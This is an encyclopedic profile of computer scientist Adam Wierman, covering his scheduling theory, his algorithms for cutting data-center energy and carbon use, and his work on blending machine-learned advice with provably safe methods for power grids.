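# Adam Wierman: career, research and the path to AI's environmental costs

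## Career, posts and early work on fair scheduling

Adam Wierman is a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he holds the Carl F Braun chair in computing and mathematical sciences. He studies the mathematics of allocating scarce resources, such as deciding which job a server should run next or how much of a data center to keep switched on. A data center is a building or campus that houses servers and their power supply and cooling. Large AI models run in data centers, and this connection brought Wierman, a specialist in queues, into debates about AI. Since 2024, he and Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, have published estimates of the harm to human health from data centers' air pollution.

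Within computer science, his reputation is older and rests on other work. The Computing Research Association and the Federation of American Scientists, in profiles both titled *Adam Wierman*, describe him as best known for designing algorithms for sustainable data centers. The Federation adds that he often consults and advises in that field, which is relevant when he comments on the industry.

### From Carnegie Mellon to Caltech

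Wierman earned his bachelor's degree in 2001, his master's in 2004 and his doctorate in 2007, all at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Caltech's *Adam Wierman*, he joined the institute as an assistant professor in 2007 and became a full professor in 2012 and Braun Professor in 2024. He skipped the rank of associate professor because Caltech had largely dropped it by then.

Wierman told David Zierler in the oral history *Adam Wierman* (2022) that he started in civil engineering and moved through psychology, statistics and mathematics before declaring a computer science major in his final year. He also joked that his work is a "convex combination" (a weighted average) of the interests of his father, an applied mathematician at Johns Hopkins, and his mother, who worked in air quality management for the state of Maryland.

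From 2015 to 2020, Wierman was executive officer for computing and mathematical sciences, in effect the head of the department. When he arrived in 2007, Caltech had about ten undergraduates majoring in computer science. By 2022, according to figures he gave Zierler, more than half of its undergraduates were majoring in a subject his department taught, while the department had 19 full-time faculty posts. He had forecast this growth to the faculty board in the mid-2010s but found it hard to convince anyone outside the department, because the other majors were all losing students gradually and their faculty had not yet noticed. Caltech could not hire in proportion without giving half its faculty posts to one field, so the department hired teaching faculty, set up a data science major that professors outside the department could help supervise, and took on 20 to 25 postdoctoral researchers at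 a time. By his account, the share of women among computer science majors rose from about 20% to 45% during his five years as executive officer.

His other administrative post was at Information Science and Technology, a Caltech institute that dates from about 2003 and funds research combining computer science with other disciplines. Caltech's directory entry *Adam Wierman* lists him as associate director in 2015–16 and director from 2016 to 2025, although a Caltech page of July 2026 still lists him as director. The job was partly a response to the same shortage. Three or four machine learning professors could not help everyone on campus who wanted to use their methods, so the institute offered seed money and fellowships to people willing to connect machine learning with other fields.

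Carnegie Mellon's computer science school gave Wierman its dissertation award in 2007, and the US National Science Foundation gave him an early-career grant in 2009. SIGMETRICS, the performance-analysis group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), named him its Rising Star in 2011, and he won the William R. Bennett Prize of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) in 2014. He has also won "test of time" awards from SIGMETRICS and the networking conference INFOCOM. The ACM made him a Distinguished Member in 2023. The IEEE included him in its 2025 class of fellows "for contributions to algorithms and scheduling theory in sustainable computing", as quoted in Caltech's *Adam Wierman Named IEEE Fellow*. In January 2026, Caltech's *Adam Wierman Named 2025 ACM Fellow* (2026) announced that he had also joined the ACM's 2025 class of fellows.

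### The people he worked with

New doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon spend their first weeks listening to short pitches from the faculty. Mor Harchol-Balter, who supervised Wierman's doctorate, recruited him by presenting a set of open questions and inviting students to come back with an answer. Two of those questions led to papers in his first year.

At Caltech, Wierman began working with Steven Low, a networking theorist who had just returned from running a start-up, and Mani Chandy, who worked on distributed systems (many computers acting together). The three pooled their students in a group that Chandy named the Rigorous Systems Research Group. A student could work with any of them, and one graduated with four advisers. Wierman credits Low in particular with showing him that a theorist could carry an idea through to a working system and then return to theory.

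Wierman learned economics from two economists, John Ledyard and Federico Echenique. Ledyard, an expert on auction design who had studied the failures of California's electricity market in the early 2000s, taught a course with him that alternated computer science and economics lectures. They later worked together on energy markets. Wierman's work with Echenique was mostly pure theory. Computer scientists had proved that finding the equilibrium prices of some markets is computationally infeasible. Some of them took this as a blow to the idea of equilibrium itself, because they doubted that a market could find what a computer cannot. Echenique and Wierman answered that economists choose models to fit data. They proved that, whatever the data, some model fits them perfectly and has an equilibrium that is easy to compute. Hard cases still exist, but economists never need them to explain what they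 observe. The two also redesigned the lottery that assigns children to public schools in Pasadena.

### Which job first?

Wierman's doctorate was shaped by the question of which scheduling policy gives the smallest average response time when jobs queue for a single server. A scheduling policy is the rule the server uses to choose which waiting job to work on next, and a job's response time is the time from its arrival to its completion.

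The policy that minimizes average response time had been in textbooks for decades. Under shortest remaining processing time (SRPT), the server always works on the job with the least work left and switches immediately if a shorter one arrives. Harchol-Balter asked her students to prove that this is optimal, and the core of the proof is a swap. If the server is working on one job while another with less work remaining waits, the time it will spend on the two can be reassigned so that the shorter job goes first. The later of their two finishing times stays the same, since the total work has not changed, and the earlier one becomes earlier. No other job is affected, so the average can only fall. The argument holds for any arrival times and any mix of job sizes.

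Yet almost nobody used it. In *The Case for SRPT Scheduling in Web Servers*, Harchol-Balter, Crovella and Park (1998) listed the reasons: operators often did not know how long a job would take, switching between jobs adds overhead, there was little evidence of the benefit in practice, and people feared that large jobs would starve, waiting indefinitely behind smaller ones. Most systems instead used some form of processor sharing, in which the server divides its capacity evenly among all the jobs present.

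For example, a server that does one unit of work per unit of time might have one job of size 10 and ten jobs of size 1 all waiting at time 0.

| Policy | Small jobs finish at | Large job finishes at | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large job first | 11, 12, … 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Equal sharing | 11 | 20 | about 11.8 |
| SRPT | 1, 2, … 10 | 20 | about 6.8 |

Under equal sharing, each job gets an eleventh of the server, so the small jobs all finish at time 11. The large job then has the server to itself for its last nine units and finishes at 20. SRPT cuts the mean finishing time by more than two fifths, and the large job still finishes at 20.

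The result depends on the sizes being so unequal. If the same 20 units of work were split into eleven equal jobs, SRPT would do no better than serving them in order of arrival, and both would give a mean of about 10.9. Wierman's doctoral thesis, *Scheduling for Today's Computer Systems* (2007), made the same comparison for a server with jobs arriving at random. SRPT and first-come-first-served gave identical results when all jobs were the same size, but SRPT did far better than both alternatives when sizes varied widely and the server was reasonably busy. On a lightly used server, the queue is short, so its order hardly matters.

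The sizes of computing jobs follow heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few very large values make up much of the total. Wierman cites measurements of web file sizes and of how long programs run on Unix machines. In a bell curve, by contrast, most values sit near the average and huge ones almost never occur. First-come-first-served is a sensible rule when job sizes follow a bell curve, but when they are heavy-tailed, a huge job eventually arrives and everything behind it waits. Wierman stayed interested in the subject and co-wrote a book on it, *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*.

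### When is SRPT fair?

In the example, the large job could safely go last because no other jobs were coming. The operators worried about a server on which small jobs never stop arriving.

Settling the question requires a definition of fairness, and equal sharing provides one. The standard model has one server, jobs that arrive at random, and job sizes drawn independently from any distribution. The load, ρ, is the fraction of time the server is busy. Under equal sharing, a job of size x has a mean response time of x/(1 − ρ), so at a load of 0.8, jobs of every size take on average five times as long as they would on an empty machine. Bansal and Harchol-Balter (2001), in *Analysis of SRPT Scheduling*, give this equal slowdown as the reason people regarded the policy as fair. Harchol-Balter and Wierman used equal sharing as their benchmark. They defined a policy as fair to jobs of size x if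 the mean response time of those jobs is at most x/(1 − ρ), and as fair overall if this holds for every x.

Does SRPT pass? Its response time has two parts: the wait until the server first touches the job, and the stretch from then until it finishes. Let λ be the arrival rate, X the size of a random job and ρₓ the load that comes from jobs no larger than x. The mean wait is a classical formula:

λ E[min(X, x)²] / (2(1 − ρₓ)²)

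The second part works in the job's favour. Once a job has started, only an arrival smaller than what is left of it can interrupt, so its priority rises as it shrinks. One can show that this second part undercuts the whole benchmark x/(1 − ρ) by at least

λ E[min(X, x)²] / (1 − ρ)

The saving is at least as large as the wait whenever 2(1 − ρₓ)² is at least 1 − ρ. Since ρₓ cannot exceed ρ, this always holds at loads up to one half. So on a server busy no more than half the time, jobs of every size do at least as well under SRPT as under equal sharing, whatever the distribution of sizes. This is the "All-Can-Win" theorem, which Harchol-Balter (2013) proves as a textbook result in *Scheduling*.

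At loads above one half, the answer depends on the workload. At a load of 0.9, the inequality still holds for jobs of a given size as long as jobs up to that size make up no more than about 86% of the work. If the largest 1% of jobs account for half of all the work, as can happen with a heavy tail, at least 99% of jobs are no worse off under SRPT. But at the same load, the operators were right about workloads whose job sizes are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The same formulas then give the largest jobs a mean response time of about 32 times their size, compared with 10 times under equal sharing.

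The first paper to come out of the puzzle dealt with the largest jobs in a heavy-tailed distribution. If job sizes have no upper limit and their variance is finite, the mean wait levels off at a fixed value as job size grows, and becomes negligible relative to the size of a huge job. The ratio of response time to size then tends to 1/(1 − ρ), the same ratio that equal sharing gives. Wierman and Harchol-Balter had expected the largest jobs to be treated worst, so that showing they were treated fairly would show that all jobs were. Instead, medium-sized jobs fared worst. Wierman explained to Zierler that a very large job stays long enough to catch up when nothing else is in the queue, while a medium job is overtaken by small ones and may finish before the queue is ever otherwise empty.

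In *Classifying scheduling policies with respect to unfairness in an M/GI/1* (2003), the two of them used this test to sort families of policies into three types of unfairness, and examined which jobs are treated unfairly. SRPT's fairness varies with the load and the job sizes.

This is narrower than Wierman's claim in the interview that SRPT is better than equal sharing for jobs of every size. That claim is proven for loads up to one half. At higher loads it fails for some job-size distributions, and the case for SRPT on a busy server depends as much on the observation that job sizes are heavy-tailed as on a proof. The benchmark also concerns averages, so a policy can meet it and still sometimes leave a large job waiting a very long time. The thesis therefore examines other standards too, including how predictable response times are and how far a policy respects the order in which jobs arrived.

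The thesis also discusses a way to repair the policy, the Fair Sojourn Protocol. The server works only on the job that would finish first if all jobs shared the server equally. No job finishes later than it would have under equal sharing, and most finish sooner. In the example above, the protocol produces the same schedule as SRPT.

### Theorems for policies nobody has written down yet

By the time Wierman was writing the thesis, engineers had begun to try these ideas, and he had noticed that none of them ran SRPT itself. A web server can read the size of the file it is sending but can only estimate network delays. Designers used five or ten priority levels where the theory has infinitely many, because switching adds overhead. A router cannot determine in advance how long a stream of packets will be, so one successful design gave priority to whichever stream had received the least service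 so far. Each was a reasonable approximation, and response times fell sharply. In a web server that Harchol-Balter's group modified, response times for large files did not get worse. But the theorems covered only pure SRPT, so strictly speaking they did not apply to any of these systems.

There were too many variants to analyse separately, so Wierman wrote down the properties they had in common and proved bounds for every policy with those properties. The best known of the classes he defined this way is SMART, first published in 2005. Its main condition is that a job must take priority over any other whose remaining work exceeds the first job's original size; two further conditions keep the ordering consistent over time. SRPT meets these conditions, and so does a policy that ranks jobs by original size alone. The conditions deliberately leave many pairs of jobs unranked so that an engineer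 can order them however the system requires. In the standard single-server model, every SMART policy has a mean response time at most twice the optimum. A wider version of the class includes policies that work from estimated sizes, so that a designer can see how much a poor estimate worsens performance.

Wierman explained the practical benefit to Zierler. An engineer who is only advised to favour small jobs gets no further help from theory when building the system. But if the finished system, including any improvised parts, still satisfies the conditions, its performance should stay within a known bound, and measurements outside that bound show that something has gone wrong.

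The thesis was less conclusive about systems with several servers, where SRPT is not optimal in general and one large job no longer blocks all the others. Others have since filled part of that gap. *SRPT for Multiserver Systems* (2018) proved that the policy's mean response time approaches the best achievable as the load nears capacity. For a single server with unknown job sizes, Scully, Grosof and Harchol-Balter describe a more complicated rule, the Gittins policy, as optimal. If the distribution of job sizes makes a job less likely to finish soon the longer it has run, the Gittins policy reduces to serving whichever job has had the least service, much as the router designers had done.

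It is hard to measure how much this work changed practice. Wierman says that the fairness proofs made large companies willing to schedule by job size, and that doing so is now common. He is well placed to know, but he has a stake in the claim, and working demonstrations by Harchol-Balter's other students presumably also helped persuade the companies. The work's academic influence is easier to trace. In August 2022 Wierman said he had just sat on the committee of one of Harchol-Balter's students, who had redone Wierman's thesis "but better", with a broader class and deeper results. The description fits Scully (2022), whose committee included Wierman.

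Wierman himself had left the topic by then. When he arrived at Caltech in 2007, he planned three or four more papers from his thesis so that he could keep publishing steadily, and called them his off-ramp. He was already putting most of his effort into studying how much electricity the same servers used.

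## Cutting the energy and carbon use of data centers

Wierman changed his research focus because of worrying forecasts of how much electricity data centers would need. The forecasts came from US government studies around 2007, when the growth of cloud computing had set off a boom in data center construction. He knew some of the people involved in the studies and could guess the findings before they came out. The machines he had spent his doctorate scheduling were becoming an environmental problem. He told Zierler that he had always cared about the environment but had never before found a way to connect it with his research.

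Wierman's memory of the numbers is less reliable. He told Zierler that data centers used 3–4% of US energy in 2007, and that a government report had projected a rise to 20–30% within 10 to 15 years. In a later interview with Caltech, he put their share at 1–1.5% of US electricity in the early 2010s and said people had feared a rise to 3–5%. The lower figure is closer to the Environmental Protection Agency's estimate. In August 2007, the agency told Congress that data centers had used about 61 billion kilowatt-hours in 2006, or 1.5% of US electricity. It thought their consumption could nearly double by 2011, which would have meant a share of roughly 2.5%.

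He also recalled that when companies first measured their buildings, the buildings drew 7 to 10 or more units of electricity for every unit that reached a server. Engineers call this ratio power usage effectiveness. Some buildings may have been that bad, but the agency's report treated a ratio of about 2 as typical. Even at 2, cooling and power conversion used as much electricity as the computing. Wierman says the ratio is now about 1.05. That improvement came largely from better buildings, while his best-known work is about how many servers to run, when and where.

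### When to switch off one server

In 2007, operators generally left every server on in case they needed it. This was expensive because even an efficient server drew almost half its peak power when nearly idle. Switching servers off when demand is low saves power, but the operator does not know when demand will return, and restarting a server also has a cost.

Suppose an idle server costs $1 an hour to keep on and $4 to restart. Leaving it on would be cheaper if the operator knew that the next job was three hours away, but switching it off at once would be cheaper if the job was ten hours away. Without that knowledge, a good rule is to wait four hours and then switch off. If a job arrives within the four hours, the operator has spent no more than someone with perfect foresight. In the worst case, a job arrives just after the switch-off, and the operator pays $8 ($4 for idling and $4 for restarting)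 instead of the $4 it would have cost with foresight.

A method like this, which must make each decision without knowing what comes next, is an online algorithm. Its competitive ratio is the highest possible ratio of its cost to the lowest cost achievable with full knowledge of the future. The four-hour rule has a ratio of 2, which is lower than that of any other fixed waiting time. Switching off after two hours can cost 6 when the lowest achievable cost is 2, and waiting eight hours can cost 12 when the lowest is 4, so both have a ratio of 3. Choosing the waiting time at random from a suitable distribution lowers the ratio to about 1.58 on average.

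### Thousands of servers

Lin, Wierman and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic right-sizing for power-proportional data centers*, extended the problem to a whole data center. Minghong Lin was one of Wierman's first students. In each time slot t, the operator chooses the number of running servers, x(t), to minimize the total of

f_t(x(t)) + β · max(0, x(t) − x(t−1))

The first term is the operating cost, which covers electricity and the revenue lost when too few servers make customers wait. It can change from slot to slot with demand and the price of power. The only condition is that f_t be convex, which roughly means that each extra server helps less than the one before. The second term adds β each time a server is switched on.

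The size of β depends on what it includes. In the journal version, Lin, Wierman and colleagues (2013) estimate that the energy and delay of a restart are worth between a few seconds and several minutes of running a server. Including wear on the hardware raises that to about an hour. Operators also told them they feared that servers would not come back on at all, and including this fear could raise β to many hours.

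The usual approach at the time was to forecast a short stretch ahead, work out the best plan for it, carry out the first step and then plan again. The performance guarantee for this approach depends on β and the length of the forecast. With ten-minute slots, a half-hour forecast and a β worth one hour of running, the proven ratio is 2.5. The ratio rises to 37 if β is worth a day of running.

Lin and colleagues found a rule, lazy capacity provisioning, whose guarantee does not depend on either. In every slot, the algorithm calculates two numbers from the history so far. The lower number is how many servers the cheapest plan would have running now if no more work ever arrived, so the plan switches a server on only if the work so far justifies the cost of doing so. The upper number comes from the same calculation, but with β charged for switching servers off instead of on, as though demand were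 about to become unlimited. The best number of servers in hindsight always lies between the two. If the current number does too, the algorithm keeps it; otherwise it moves to the nearer bound. For the single server above, this gives the four-hour rule.

The idea came from looking at the problem backwards. With full knowledge of the future, the cheapest schedule follows the same lazy rule, but starting at the last slot and working towards the first. An operator cannot do that, and the theorem limits the price of going forwards instead:

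cost of the algorithm ≤ cost of the best schedule + 2 × switching cost of the best schedule

Since switching is only part of the total cost, the competitive ratio is at most 3. This bound holds for any workload and any convex operating costs, even with no forecast beyond the current slot. The inequality gives a tighter bound when switching is a small share of the total. If the best schedule spends 5% of its budget on switching, for example, the algorithm costs at most 10% more than that schedule. Data centers that follow a daily rhythm and switch most servers about once a day are closer to this case. But the algorithm's general bound cannot be lowered below 3, because some contrived workloads push its ratio arbitrarily close to 3 however long the forecast.

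Others have since studied how far this ratio can be improved. The original model allows fractions of a server. *Optimal Algorithms for Right-Sizing Data Centers* (2018) showed that when the number of servers must be whole, the lazy rule still achieves a ratio of 3 and no deterministic algorithm can beat it, although a randomized one can reach 2. The problem is easier if a running server uses a fixed amount of energy per hour, as *Simple and Effective Dynamic Provisioning for Power-Proportional Data Centers* (2011) assumed. If each new job goes to the server that emptied most recently, every server can apply its own version of the four-hour rule, and the ratio is 2 at worst. It falls steadily to 1 as the forecast lengthens to cover the waiting period (four hours in the example), and longer forecasts don't improve it further.

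### How much would it save?

Lin and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations based on records of activity from two Microsoft systems. One record covered 48 hours on eight servers of the email service Hotmail in August 2008, and the other covered a week at a small research data center in Cambridge in 2007. They compared the algorithm with the best fixed number of servers, chosen with the whole workload known in advance. This was a deliberately demanding baseline, since real operators keep a good deal more capacity in reserve.

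The savings depended mostly on how far peak demand exceeded the average. Hotmail's peak was 1.64 times its mean, and the lazy rule cut total costs by about 5%, out of a possible 8%. The Cambridge center's peak was 4.64 times its mean, and its savings were several times larger. Savings were generally 5–10% when the peak was twice the mean and about 30% when it was three times the mean. According to the paper, a ratio of two is common in large data centers, and higher ratios are common in small and medium ones. The method therefore saves the smallest percentage for the companies with the most servers, although their bills are big enough for a few percent to matter. The paper put electricity for a typical 50,000-server center at around $1 million a month.

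The savings disappeared once β exceeded the length of the quiet periods, so an operator who believed that restarts were very risky was right to leave servers on. Background work could also shrink the savings, because a company can use servers at night for jobs such as maintenance or tuning a search engine instead of switching them off. Switching off still saved a significant amount when background work was a little over 10% of the load at Hotmail, and up to nearly 60% at the Cambridge center.

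### Moving work to cleaner power

A company with data centers in several regions can also choose where to run a job. By 2011, researchers had proposed sending work to wherever electricity was cheapest, a practice called geographical load balancing. *Greening geographical load balancing* (2011), a paper from Wierman's group, pointed out that this could lower a company's bill while raising its total energy use, and examined whether the same method could reduce fossil fuel use.

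Suppose a batch of work needs 120 kilowatt-hours at site A, where power comes mostly from coal, costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and emits 0.8 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. At site B, which has more efficient cooling and a lot of wind power, the same work needs 100 kilowatt-hours, and each costs 8 cents and emits 0.3 kg. A program that minimizes cost sends the work to A, which saves $2 but uses 20% more energy and emits 96 kg of carbon dioxide instead of 30 kg. If A's price rose above about 6.7 cents, the same program would send the work to B.

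The paper found that load balancing cuts fossil fuel use substantially if the price of electricity rises and falls with the share coming from fossil fuels at that moment. With other prices, it may not. The paper also gave two algorithms that let the sites reach the best allocation without a central controller. Later research in the group found that sending work to wherever wind and solar power was available greatly reduced the renewable capacity a company would need, and that the best mix had much more wind than solar.

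Using less energy can conflict with using cleaner energy. *On the Fundamental Energy Trade-offs of Geographical Load Balancing* (2017) notes that using more green energy can increase total consumption, for example when the greener site is less efficient. The regional averages in the example can also mislead. If other customers already use all of B's wind power, the extra 100 kilowatt-hours will come from whichever power station can raise its output, and that station may burn gas or coal.

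### The Hewlett-Packard trial

Data centers can shift work to a different time only if the jobs can wait. Hewlett-Packard (HP) had plenty of such jobs because it rendered video for films, and a rendering job that takes days can slow down at night and speed up when the sun is out. HP also already measured its power use, unlike many companies.

*Renewable and cooling aware workload management for sustainable data centers* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2012) describes the resulting system. Wierman and his student Zhenhua Liu, both at Caltech, wrote the paper with six researchers at HP Labs. The software forecasts the supply of renewable power and the demand for computing. It then schedules jobs for the hours when power is plentiful and cooling is efficient, taking into account whether outside air can replace the chillers. The team built the system and evaluated it with records from real data centers.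 They report that it cut both electricity bills and consumption of non-renewable power by up to 60% compared with existing methods, while still giving customers the promised level of service.

Wierman described more impressive results to Zierler. In one session, he said that a test center in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a large solar array on its roof, used the algorithms for a couple of weeks and drew 80–85% less power from the grid. In another, he said it had been about 90% off the grid on average over a long period. HP called it the first net-zero data center, but Wierman concedes that it "wasn't really net-zero", only close.

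These figures probably measure different things. Solar panels reduce the power a building draws from the grid whatever software it runs, so the panels may account for much of the 80–90% figure. The 60% figure compares ways of managing a data center, so it better indicates how much the scheduling added, although it is the best result, not the average. The data center served no outside users, so the trial did not show whether customers would notice the scheduling.

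According to Wierman, the hardest part was finding out what HP wanted to minimize. His group spent about a year and a half working with a dozen HP employees to assign costs to delays, restarts and lost reliability. The theory represents these costs as f_t and β.

### Resistance, then adoption

Most of the industry was less welcoming. At early conferences, company engineers told Wierman that the ideas were unrealistic, too expensive or a threat to reliability. Lin and Liu spent summers at companies trying to promote the research, but the companies did not know how much energy the different parts of their systems used, so the students built measurement tools instead. Through the 2010s, many companies responded to criticism, including yearly scorecards from Greenpeace, by buying solar power or carbon credits without changing their operations. Wierman learned to present his work as a way to save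 money.

HP turned the software into a product called the EcoPOD, a modular unit that could adjust its computing to the price and availability of energy. Wierman says Apple used many of them, but probably to respond to prices, not carbon.

Large-scale adoption began at Google around 2020. Ana Radovanovic, whom Wierman had known since she was a doctoral student, led a team that built a carbon-aware scheduler for the company's data centers. Searches, videos and email still run immediately. For work that can wait up to a day, the system sets hourly limits on computing capacity, which are tighter when the local grid is expected to be dirtiest. Wierman was delighted that Google was using ideas his group had published eight years earlier, along with its own and others' work. Google's engineers reported in 2021 that the scheduler lowered power use by only about 1–2% in the most carbon-intensive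 hours. The company has since extended the approach to helping the grid, and in 2025 announced agreements with two US utilities to reduce machine learning work when they are short of power. Microsoft has also adopted carbon-aware scheduling, according to Wierman, but as of late 2022 most mid-sized companies had not.

Wierman told Zierler that without the field he helped to found, data centers would be using dozens of percent of US electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that their consumption grew by only about 4% between 2010 and 2014, when it was 1.8% of the national total. It attributed the slow growth to companies buying fewer additional servers, using them more fully and running more efficient equipment and buildings. Switching servers off or letting them idle at lower power counts among these measures, but carbon-aware scheduling does not, since by Wierman's own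 account companies hardly used it until the end of the decade.

### Paying for flexibility

A company that postpones computing work gets its results late and leaves machines idle, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else on the grid. Grids need their full capacity for only a few hours a year, such as the hottest afternoons of summer. If a data center cuts its electricity use in those hours, the region may not have to build another power station. Utilities can pay customers to make such cuts, a practice called demand response, but Wierman says data centers earned nothing from these programs in the early 2010s.

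He concluded that electricity markets needed redesigning along with the software, and worked on this with Steven Low, Mani Chandy and the economist John Ledyard. Southern California Edison used some of their ideas in demand response trials, and utilities in Colorado tested designs that the group had developed with HP. A more basic, longer-term problem is that electricity markets set prices by the cost of producing one more unit, which is close to zero for sun and wind. On a grid that ran on them alone, prices would also be near zero, and generators could not recover their construction costs.

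The group also found a new way to manipulate electricity prices, which vary by place and jump when the power lines into an area are full. Suppose a company controls the solar panels on 100,000 roofs and is selling 100 megawatt-hours at $30 each, for $3,000. It holds back 10 megawatt-hours in a district whose incoming line is almost full. The district has to import more, the line reaches its limit, and an expensive local plant sets the price at $50. The company's remaining 90 megawatt-hours earn $4,500. Regulators traditionally look for this kind of manipulation by watching the largest generators, but this company's generators are all rooftop panels. Wierman says that the group gave this example "to anyone who would listen" and that it influenced the rules for such companies.

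### A 45% cut by 2030

In 2024, the US National Science Foundation announced a five-year, $12 million project to reduce computing's carbon footprint by 45% by 2030. David Brooks of Harvard and Benjamin Lee of the University of Pennsylvania lead it, and Wierman is on the team. In Caltech's *Sustainable Computing in the New World of AI*, he criticized the yearly net-zero targets that many companies had adopted. A company can meet such a target by buying as much solar power as it consumes over the year, yet still run on gas every night. The project aims to match data centers' power use to the clean supply each hour by shifting computing work to other times and places. It also covers the carbon emitted in making the hardware, for which there was no agreed measure.

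Wierman called the goal "doable" if the whole industry reused and recycled its hardware and coordinated its operations with the grid. In the same interview, he expected the footprint to at least double in five years if nothing changed. A 45% cut from the 2024 level would then mean avoiding nearly three quarters of the emissions otherwise expected.

The team published a research agenda, *Carbon Connect*, in 2024. Wierman has since told Caltech that data centers' electricity use is growing exponentially again and is projected to reach 15–20% of the US total within a few years. He also said that companies are abandoning their zero-carbon pledges as they install their own generators.

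## Machine learning for power grids and his view of AI risk

Around 2020, Wierman's research changed direction again. He had already moved from data centers to the wider electricity grid. One of his postdoctoral researchers there was working on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. Such programs could do well in simulation, but no operator could let one control a grid, because nobody could guarantee how it would behave in difficult conditions. By 2022, he told Zierler, finding such guarantees had become his group's biggest project.

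Grid engineers can prove, under stated assumptions, that voltages will stay stable, that no line will carry more than its safe limit and that a failure in one area will not spread to the next. Reliability standards require the grid to keep working through specified kinds of bad events, no matter how well it performs on average. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on AI and operations research, argues that AI agents will have to work within these guarantees and standards rather than replace them.

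Wierman saw no comparable assurance for AI. He gave the example of a self-driving car's vision system, which can read a stop sign as an 80-mile-an-hour speed limit if the sign has a few pieces of tape on it. Engineers can neither explain the mistake nor rule out others like it. If anyone deployed AI in critical infrastructure that day, he said in June 2022, "I would be terrified because we just don't understand the failure modes". But he didn't think such assurance was impossible.

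One company Wierman worked with had two teams scheduling its power generation. The first had built a deep-learning system to coordinate wind, solar and conventional plants. The second maintained a provably safe method, which the company used. The learning system worked well in some simulations and failed in others, so the chief technology officer could never choose it. Wierman's group offered a program of about 20 lines that combines recommendations from both systems. He said it could keep 90% of the learning system's performance gains and still be trustworthy.

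### Using a forecast that may be wrong

Researchers judge such combinations by two properties. Consistency measures how close the cost comes to the minimum when the prediction is right. Robustness limits how far the cost can exceed the minimum when the prediction is wrong. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii introduced both terms in 2018, in work on which data a computer should keep in fast memory. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), the corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, applied them to problems like switching off an idle server.

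Take again the server that costs $1 an hour to idle and $4 to restart. Suppose the operator now has a forecast of when the next job will arrive. Following it blindly gives the lowest possible cost when it is right, but the loss has no limit when it is wrong. If the forecast is for a short gap, for example, the operator leaves the server on, and it may idle for 40 hours and cost $40 instead of $4. Kumar and colleagues' rule uses the forecast to adjust the waiting time instead:

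| Forecast | Switch off after | Cost if the forecast is right | Worst case if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 4 hours or more | 2 hours | $6 instead of $4 (1.5 times) | $6 instead of $2 (3 times) |
| Gap under 4 hours | 8 hours | The minimum | $12 instead of $4 (3 times) |

With no forecast, the four-hour rule costs at most twice the minimum. The operator therefore gives up some worst-case protection in return for a better result when the forecast is good.

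A number λ between 0 and 1 controls this trade-off. The server switches off after 4λ hours if the forecast gap is long and after 4/λ hours if it is short. The cost is at most 1 + λ times the minimum if the forecast is correct and 1 + 1/λ times the minimum if it is wrong. The table uses λ = 1/2. An operator who trusts the forecast more might choose λ = 1/4, which gives limits of 1.25 and 5 times the minimum. At λ = 1, the server waits four hours in both cases, so the forecast has no effect.

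At λ = 1/2, each hour of error in the forecast adds at most $2 to the guaranteed cost. Choosing the waiting time at random improves both guarantees, to about 1.27 and 2.54 on average for the same λ. Wei and Zhang (2020) proved in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* that no rule, random or not, can improve one guarantee without worsening the other.

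### Blending advice with a trusted method

Christianson, Handina and Wierman (2022), in *Chasing Convex Bodies and Functions with Black-Box Advice*, studied a much more general problem, in which an operator must choose many quantities at once, such as the output of every generator in a region. As in the data center problem, the total cost combines a convex operating cost with a switching cost, which here depends on the distance between one list of quantities and the next.

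Worst-case guarantees are poor when the list is long. With 100 quantities and ordinary straight-line distance, no algorithm can guarantee a cost below 10 times the minimum, and the best guarantee known in 2022 was 101 times. A machine-learned system may do far better on typical days, so the incentive to use one is strong. Christianson and colleagues treat it as a "black box", meaning they see its decisions but assume nothing about how it makes them or how good they are. They measure consistency against the cost of following the advice, which may not be the best possible.

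Until then, every method for more than one quantity had switched between the advice and a trusted algorithm. Christianson and colleagues proved that no deterministic method of this kind can limit the damage from bad advice and also guarantee a cost below three times that of the advice. An operator with an excellent learning system could therefore pay three times what the system alone would have cost.

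Blending the two recommendations avoids this barrier. If the advice is to run a generator at 80 megawatts and the trusted algorithm chooses 100, the operator might run it at 90. Because the costs are convex, a halfway plan never costs more than the average of the two. The group's first blending method lowers the ratio to just above √2, or about 1.41, when distance is measured in a straight line. If the two recommendations are always within a fixed distance of each other, a second method brings the ratio as close to 1 as the operator likes. Lowering the ratio weakens the protection against bad advice. With the second method, halving the ratio's excess over 1 roughly doubles the worst-case bound.

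Wierman described the aim in stronger terms to Zierler, saying the combined system would match the machine learning when that worked well but "never violates the guarantees that the trusted algorithm would've given you". The proven guarantees on cost are weaker. Even in the one-server example, a wrong forecast can lead to three times the minimum cost, while the trusted four-hour rule never costs more than twice the minimum. His claim is more accurate for physical limits, because if two plans both respect a convex limit, such as a cap on total power, any blend of them does too.

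Many grid decisions aren't convex, however. A power station, for example, is either on or off. Christianson and colleagues cite a result by Rutten and colleagues, also from 2022, showing that for one class of problems without convex costs, the worst-case bound has to grow exponentially as the operator demands better consistency.

Nicolas Christianson, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Wierman, has since refined the theory with other colleagues. In *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Li, Christianson and Li (2025) point out that the usual definitions are based only on the worst forecast an operator could receive. A rule can be optimal by them and still waste money after other forecasts. In the table above, for example, after a forecast of a short gap, waiting four hours is as good as waiting eight if the forecast is right, and it limits the cost to twice the minimum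 instead of three times if the forecast is wrong.

Li and colleagues give a general procedure for finding such improvements. It sets a limit on the worst case, finds the best consistency possible for the given forecast, and then reduces the worst case as far as possible without losing that consistency. In tests on power management records and on trading in a stock volatility index, their rules did significantly better than earlier ones for most forecasts.

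A rule fitted closely to a forecast can perform badly when the forecast is slightly wrong. If a job is forecast to arrive in exactly five hours, an operator who waits slightly longer than that before switching off pays $5 when the forecast is right, but $9 if the job arrives a few minutes after the switch-off. Li and colleagues therefore also define a form of consistency that allows for small errors.

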